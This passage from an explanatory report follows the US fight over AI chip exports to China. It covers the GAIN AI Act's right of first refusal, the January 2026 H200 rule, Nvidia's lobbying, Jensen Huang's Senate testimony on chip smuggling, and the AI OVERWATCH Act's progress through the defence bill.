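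Americans for Responsible Innovation supplied most of the evidence, in a letter it signed with American Compass, a conservative think tank. Besides the Blackwell waiting time, the groups cited analysts who expected advanced packaging, the step that joins processors to their memory, to remain a bottleneck through 2028. They also quoted Huang telling investors in August that "Everything's sold out", including the H100 and H200.

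That quotation sounds more like market talk than a statement about Nvidia's stock. In the version given by Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*, Huang begins with "The buzz is" and goes on to describe start-ups scrambling for capacity. On 2 September, Nvidia said that its cloud partners could rent out every H100 and H200 they had online, but that it could still fill every new order for those chips "without delay", according to TipRanks' *Nvidia says rumors of sold out chips categorically false*. A start-up can therefore struggle to rent an H200 while Nvidia has H200s to sell. Nvidia gave no such assurance about Blackwell, the newer generation, saying only that selling H20s did not reduce Blackwell supply.

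Whether Nvidia's claim of "no impact" was true depends on where the H20s came from. Nvidia had unsold H20s left after the April 2025 ban, and selling those required no new production. But TSMC's factories were reportedly full in the summer of 2025, and TSMC had given the H20's capacity to other customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia H20 AI GPU inventory is limited*. Making more H20s would have meant taking capacity from another customer, though not necessarily an American AI company. Nvidia's claim is therefore hard to believe for anything beyond existing stock.

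Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund similarly told Transformer that H20s share components and factories with the chips Nvidia sells to Americans, so Nvidia could make more Blackwell chips instead. Gregory Allen of CSIS went further, saying that demand had exceeded supply for every Nvidia chip made by TSMC since 2022, so any sale to China left fewer chips for other customers. The analyst Paul Triolo thought waits of several months might be normal for such complicated products.

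The evidence supports the sponsors more strongly on Blackwell and shared production than on the H100 and H200. It does not show how many American orders were late because of sales to China. The 12-month figure dates from before the H20 ban and the later reopening of sales, so those sales may have had little to do with the wait.

### Support from the cloud companies

In November 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon had joined Microsoft in backing the bill, and that the AI developer Anthropic also supported it (Business Recorder, *Amazon, Microsoft back effort to restrict Nvidia's exports to China, WSJ reports*, 2025). Meta and Google took no position. Amazon and Microsoft are among Nvidia's biggest customers, so both would benefit from getting chips before Chinese buyers. They also liked the exemption for trusted companies, which would make it easier for them to expand abroad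 (investingLive, *Amazon, Microsoft back bill curbing Nvidia's China chip exports*, 2025).

Their support is weaker evidence of how the act would affect start-ups and universities, which the September text named as intended beneficiaries. American Action Forum's *The GAIN AI Act in Context* argues that such buyers often cannot afford the chips and have to rent from the big cloud companies, which already buy most of the supply. First refusal would not change that. Both standalone bills also forbid BIS to choose between American buyers, so a university would have no priority over Amazon. It might still benefit if the cloud companies bought more chips and had more to rent out.

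### The case against the bill in Washington's think tanks

Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) argued that the Act would lower prices for American chips. A Chinese buyer who knows that an American can take over the deal at the last minute has less reason to negotiate, and public notice would help foreign chipmakers compete. Discouraging buyers is a familiar problem with rights of first refusal, and it matters most when bidders spend a lot of time and money preparing an offer. It seems less serious for a standard product that many customers want. The Senate bill also let sellers keep their prices and customers out of the notice, which removed much of the information that competitors could use.

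Brookings's objection to vagueness was stronger. A regulator might punish a seller for a forecast that seemed reasonable when it was made but later proved wrong. The Senate bill limits this risk by tying the forecast to information the seller already has. But it lets BIS decide which lead times are "commercially standard", and a cautious company that quotes long delivery times could end up in a dispute with officials who prefer shorter ones.

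The same commentary argued that electricity, not chips, was holding back American AI. It quoted Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, who said in October that the company had been short of "the space or the power" and not of processors. Amazon's chief executive said that power might be the bottleneck for now, and that it could later move to chips. These are the customers best placed to get chips, so their experience is a poor guide to a start-up's. Both companies also backed the bill, which suggests that they expected priority to be worth something. (Both donate to Brookings, which disclosed this, so the commentary went against its donors' position.)

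The trade lawyer Thomas Howell argued in CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI* that the bill was protectionist because it would ration weaker chips that were "not otherwise restricted for Chinese users". But the H20 had needed a licence since April. Howell is still right that rules reserving chips for American buyers are industrial policy, even if they also serve other aims. The sponsors would answer that computing power is a matter of national security, so industrial policy and security cannot be separated.

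Howell also denied that there was a shortage, quoting White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, who said in July that there were "more than enough chips" for the next couple of years. This is hard to reconcile with the charge of rationing, since a seller with enough chips for everyone has no need to ration them. If Allen, Howell's colleague at CSIS, was right that other customers would buy every chip China did not, the bill would have cost Nvidia less revenue than Howell feared.

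His warning about delay is harder to dismiss. Under the Senate bill, an American request could hold up a sale for six weeks before Nvidia applied for its licence. That is longer than BIS takes, on average, to decide an application. Sacks, the White House AI adviser, called excessive bureaucratic delays "a gift for Huawei". Another six weeks of doubt would give a Chinese customer who already worried about being cut off a reason to buy elsewhere.

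### The January 2026 rule

Some officials had questioned whether the bill was necessary, since the Commerce Department already had the power to enforce export controls, according to The Decoder's *Tech giants push for priority chip access through new export restrictions*. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security soon used that power in a rule that opened the way for H200 sales to China, with supply tests much like those in the bill.

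The exporter must provide data to support its promise not to delay American orders. The promise allows for "normal lead times" and covers orders for any of the company's advanced chips. A late Blackwell order therefore counts against an H200 sale, whether or not the two chips are comparable. Read literally, the promise also covers gaming chips. The exporter must also certify that the sale will not divert factory capacity anywhere in the world from similar or better chips for American users.

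The bill had no equivalent of the rule's 50% cap on volume. The exporter calculates that cap separately for each chip, based on the total computing power it has shipped to Americans since the chip's launch. If Americans have received 1.6 million H200s, China can receive 800,000. The allowance is therefore largest for older chips that sold well in the United States. A chip that Nvidia sells only in China would have an allowance of zero. The rule also requires the chip to have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. The H20, the chip that started the argument, seems not to qualify unless Nvidia also sold it to Americans.

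The rule is weaker than the bill in other respects. American buyers get no public notice, no waiting period and no right to take the chips. They depend on Nvidia's certificate and on BIS, which promises to check the relevant facts routinely. An application without the certificate faces a presumption of denial, whereas the bill would have required denial. BIS can also rewrite the rule without asking Congress.

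The administration had also applied these tests to the H200, a much more powerful chip than the sponsors first had in mind. The September text urged BIS to refuse licences for any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and the H200's TPP is over three times that. In the announcement by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), Kessler, the head of BIS, said that selling the chip under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Huang had been making much the same argument since the summer.

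Banks nevertheless claimed a partial victory in July 2026, when his office stated in *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) that the H200 rule had incorporated the "core principles" of the GAIN AI Act. The rule did include the protection for American orders and factory capacity, but it left out the "America-First right of first refusal" that Banks had advertised in his office's *Senator Banks Introduces GAIN AI Act* (2025). Two months after the rule came out, he was still urging Congress to pass the GAIN AI Act.

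## Huang's meetings with lawmakers and the fate of the bills

In 2025 the Trump administration made two changes Huang wanted, withdrawing the AI Diffusion Rule soon after his April visit to Washington and lifting the H20 ban in July.

Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, later said that Huang had attended a fundraising dinner with Trump at Mar-a-Lago in 2025, reportedly at $1 million a plate, and that Nvidia had given $25 million to the president's ballroom project. Huang confirmed being at Mar-a-Lago, according to *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony*, a transcript published by Decoding Fox News (2026). None of this shows that Trump changed policy in return, but Democrats began to treat Huang's access to him as an issue in itself.

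The GAIN AI Act was a different problem for Nvidia, because Congress could pass it and the administration could not simply withdraw it afterwards.

### The Senate vote and the White House

The Senate passed its annual defence bill, which included the GAIN AI Act, on 9 October 2025. The vote was 77 to 20, according to Ripon Advance's *Several Nunn-backed provisions secured in final NDAA* (2025). Senators were voting on the whole defence bill, so the margin is weak evidence of how many supported the chip measure. House and Senate negotiators then had to agree on a single text. Negotiators can drop a measure without a separate vote on it, which made the GAIN AI Act much easier to block.

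The White House opposed the GAIN AI Act. David Sacks, its AI adviser, did so openly, and officials urged members of Congress to reject the bill, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Stocktwits' *Nvidia May Have Just Scored Big In DC*. Nvidia was also lobbying against it, and Banks told the Daily Caller News Foundation that the company was spending "literally millions of dollars" in Washington to do so. A year later he put the figure at $5 million and said that Nvidia had hired dozens of lobbyists.

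Those figures come from Banks, an opponent of Nvidia, who did not explain how he separated spending on his bill from the company's other lobbying. Even if he was right, $5 million is about a thousandth of the $4.6 billion that Nvidia earned from H20s in the part of the quarter before the April ban. It would have been worth spending for even a small chance of keeping the Chinese market open.

### 3 December 2025

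Huang met Trump on 3 December and discussed export controls. Later that day he went to Capitol Hill for a closed meeting with Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee, as Brown (2025) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang meets behind closed doors with Trump, then Republican senators*.

Before the meeting, Huang told reporters that American companies should have "the best and the most and first". He said he shared concerns about selling AI chips to China, but that restrictions had not slowed Chinese progress.

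Putting American companies first sounded very close to what the GAIN AI Act would have required by law. But Huang said that the bill would harm the United States, and he welcomed reports that lawmakers had dropped it, according to Benzinga's *Nvidia CEO Huang Blasts Proposed State AI Laws Moments After Trump Meeting*. His position is consistent if Nvidia already serves Americans first and the law would only add delay. Unlike the bill, though, Huang's version would let Nvidia judge whether American customers have enough chips, and nobody who disagreed could hold up a Chinese order.

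Most of the Republicans who attended declined to discuss the meeting. Mike Rounds of South Dakota called it "a very healthy discussion". When reporters asked whether Nvidia's interests were fully aligned with national security, he replied that the company was not selling chips in China at the time, would love to compete there again some day, and recognised that export controls were important.

John Kennedy of Louisiana, a Republican on the committee, skipped the meeting because he did not consider Huang an objective source on chip sales to China. "He's got more money than the Father, the Son and the Holy Ghost," he said, "and he wants even more."

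The committee's Democrats had no chance to attend. Warren accused Huang of lobbying Republicans "in secret rather than explain himself" and demanded that he testify in public about why Nvidia wanted to "favor Chinese manufacturers over American companies". Huang had just told reporters the opposite of what she said Nvidia wanted, and a public hearing would have let senators question him about the discrepancy.

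The same day, news broke that negotiators had left the GAIN AI Act out of the defence bill. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) described this as a "massive lobbying win" in the making. The report appeared shortly before 1 p.m. in Washington, so Huang's meeting with the senators probably had little to do with the decision. A better explanation is opposition from the White House, which reportedly objected to the provision after Nvidia protested, according to The Star's *Trump signs defence bill restricting investment in Chinese tech, military firms* (2025).

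Nvidia's influence is hard to separate from Trump's own interests, though. His administration had already arranged to take a 15% cut of H20 sales, and he had used Nvidia's chips as a bargaining tool in trade talks. A law that delayed those sales would have worked against his interests even if Nvidia had not lobbied.

Trump signed the defence bill on 18 December, according to the White House's *CONGRESSIONAL BILL S. 1071 SIGNED INTO LAW* (2025). By then he had announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. Within about two weeks, Huang had both defeated a proposed law that would have slowed Nvidia's sales of weakened chips and gained permission to sell a much stronger one.

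### A declined invitation and a private dinner

In March 2026, senators from both parties asked the Commerce Department to suspend Nvidia's licences to export AI chips to China and to intermediaries. They wrote that reporting had contradicted Huang's claims that nobody was diverting chips, according to 3DTested's *US senators want to suspend Nvidia AI chip export licenses to China*.

Warren tried again to get Huang to testify. In a letter of 4 June published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), she invited him to a public hearing on AI a week later to give Nvidia's views on export controls and its business in China. He would have had five minutes to speak before taking questions. Huang declined and offered a tour of Nvidia's headquarters instead, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang won't testify before the Senate on Nvidia's China chip sales*. By then he was advising the government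 on technology as a member of Trump's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology.

At the 11 June hearing, Warren told the committee that Huang had refused to come and that Nvidia was seeking "a blank check" from the administration for sales of advanced chips (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

The following month Huang had a private dinner with Republican senators. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA CEO's Private Dinner with Republican Senators*, Senator Elizabeth Warren contrasted the dinner with his refusal to spend "even an hour" answering questions in public. She also asked whether he was lobbying senators to kill bipartisan chip bills, which by then included a new one.

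### The AI OVERWATCH Act

In July 2026 Sen. Jim Banks got his AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's next defence bill. According to *Tech* (2026), from Banks's office, two related bills were to join it through the manager's amendment, a package of changes that the defence bill's leaders assemble. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had already approved versions of all three with support from both parties, which gave them a better start than the GAIN AI Act had.

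The AI OVERWATCH Act has several parts. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, the version under negotiation in December would:

- ban sales of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months;
- give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips;
- restrict Chinese AI companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centres.

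According to an earlier summary by FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed the bill, the Commerce Department would also have to certify, to license the exports, that they would not reduce the supply of advanced chips for American customers.

That test comes closest to the GAIN AI Act, but the two bills treat a sale of Blackwell chips to a Chinese company differently. Under the GAIN AI Act, Nvidia would first have to offer the chips to Americans and certify that it had no backlog. If no American wanted them, Nvidia could apply for a licence, which BIS could still refuse. The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban the sale even if Nvidia had no other buyer.

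For an H200, the newer bill might be easier on Nvidia in one way, because the government would certify American supply. The GAIN AI Act put that duty on the seller and gave American buyers a right to take the chips. But the newer bill would add a new risk for Nvidia, a 30-day review by Congress.

It is less clear how much power that review would give Congress. Under a 1983 Supreme Court ruling, Congress can overturn an executive decision only by passing a measure and sending it to the president, who can veto it. A president who supported a chip sale could therefore probably protect it unless two-thirds of each chamber voted to override the veto. The review would still force the administration to disclose a sale before it went ahead, and a customer might not want to wait while Congress argued about it.

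The ban would bind the president more tightly. Trump had kept Blackwell chips off the Chinese market, and Banks presented his bill as writing "President Trump's restrictions" into law, which made it harder for the White House to oppose than the GAIN AI Act. But the administration had banned the H20 and then allowed it within about three months. A statutory ban was meant to prevent a similar reversal on Blackwell.

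Of the other two bills, the Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped overseas. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines in China by foreign suppliers such as the Dutch company ASML, and would give allied countries 150 days to align their own controls. Negotiators softened its servicing rules from an outright ban to a requirement that ASML get American permission to service restricted machines in China.

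Beijing denounced the package as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). In September, Nvidia and its rival AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or weaken the chip provisions, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). Trump was meeting Chinese President Xi Jinping that month, and Warren pressed Trump to confirm that Huang would not take part in the negotiations.

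Nvidia had little Chinese revenue to lose immediately. It could not sell Blackwell chips in China, had stopped selling licensed H200s there, and had told investors to expect no revenue from the country. According to Faisal, it still made $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the most recent quarter. The ban was a bigger threat to future sales. Huang wanted to sell China older American chips as newer ones replaced them, and Blackwell would soon be an older chip. An 18-month ban would cover much of the period in which Chinese customers might still want it.

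### Huang under oath

In early December 2025, Huang met President Trump and Republican senators in Washington to discuss export controls. He argued against the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to offer advanced AI chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries under US arms embargoes. Congress left the measure out of the final annual defense bill that month.

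On 1 December the House Foreign Affairs Committee questioned Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, appeared the next day. *Highlights From Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before Congress* (Wang, 2026) reports that a committee summary found the two men appeared to contradict each other on several issues. The committee has not released the full transcripts, so outsiders cannot tell whether the differences were serious or only reflected different memories.

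On 3 December, the Senate Banking Committee held the public hearing Warren had wanted for a year. The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott of South Carolina, asked Huang about smuggling. Huang replied, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

This was a clear change from his earlier denials, but it does not by itself show that he had lied, because that depends on what he knew when he made them. In her opening statement, Warren had already accused him of repeatedly lying to the public and investors to justify chip sales to China, and perhaps lying to regulators as well (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

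Nvidia sells chips to computer manufacturers, which build them into systems for data centres and cloud companies. Huang defended the company by saying that the smuggling happened after that. In his opening statement, he said he believed Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer that it thought was passing them on to China or would do so.

The statement would still be true if Nvidia had sold chips to smugglers without suspecting them. Under the export rules, "knowledge" covers more than what a company believed. It includes awareness that something is highly probable, which officials can infer from a company's deliberate avoidance of the facts. Investigators would therefore want to know what warnings Nvidia had about its customers and how it responded.

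Huang told Britt, an Alabama Republican, that Nvidia was still investigating companies linked to Megaspeed, including some affiliates it had learned about only from recent news reports. Megaspeed's ownership matters because, since October 2023, the export controls have covered companies headquartered in China even when they buy chips elsewhere. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, said that Nvidia had eventually put Megaspeed on an internal no-sell list. Huang replied that the company's ownership was not the reason and that he remembered Megaspeed as a Singaporean company with a Singaporean owner, according to the third-hour transcript from Decoding Fox News. "You sold us out just to keep that stock market high," Gallego told him, though he allowed that Huang might not have done so on purpose.

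Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, asked about companies that rent out computing power, possibly to customers linked to China's military. Huang said it was hard to know who those users were because "they're not my customers". That is a fair description of the problem, but it undermines his assurance to CNN viewers in July 2025 that they need not worry about the Chinese military using American chips. Nvidia cannot rule out military use if it doesn't know who rents its chips.

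Nvidia's answer was Fleet Intelligence, a system that helps verify the identity and location of chips the company has sold. Three days before the hearing, Nvidia said it would require foreign "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use it. This was a considerable concession, because Nvidia had opposed laws that would force it to add tracking technology. Huang acknowledged that some customers and countries might not accept the system. The Chip Security Act would make monitoring a legal duty, so Nvidia could not drop it if customers complained.

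Britt asked Huang why he still supported selling some chips to China if he accepted that Beijing was a threat. Huang argued that older American technology should be allowed to compete abroad when the government permitted it. Britt called this "totally unacceptable" and attributed his mistakes to arrogance. Banks asked how Huang could now claim to support a policy that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting. Huang said he did not recall the comment. Banks later told CNN there was a "good chance" Huang had lied to the Senate, as Parks (2026) reported in *GOP Sen. Jim Banks says 'good chance' Jensen Huang lied to Senate*.

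Nvidia said afterwards that Huang had made clear that the company complies with export law. A Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company. This supports Nvidia's defence but does not clear Megaspeed, which the department was reportedly investigating. The committee also turned to the officials who had approved Nvidia's exports, and authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

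### The defence bill in December 2026

By mid-October the House had passed its version of the new defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). As in 2025, the chip measures had to survive negotiations over a final text.

On the day of the hearing, Scott backed the chip bills for the first time, giving them the last approval they needed. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), called this a "significant endorsement". Faisal, drawing partly on Bloomberg's reporting, wrote that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to attach all three to the defence bill, but Politico's report does not confirm that agreement. Banks has since described the export controls as "baked into" the defence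 bill and urged the Senate to pass it without delay, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026).

Both chambers still have to pass the final bill, and Trump has to sign it. A White House spokesperson told Newsweek that America's most advanced chips must go to American innovators, not to Chinese shell companies. That statement is consistent with a ban on Blackwell sales, but it does not make clear whether Trump will accept Congress's review of the H200 licences he chose to allow.
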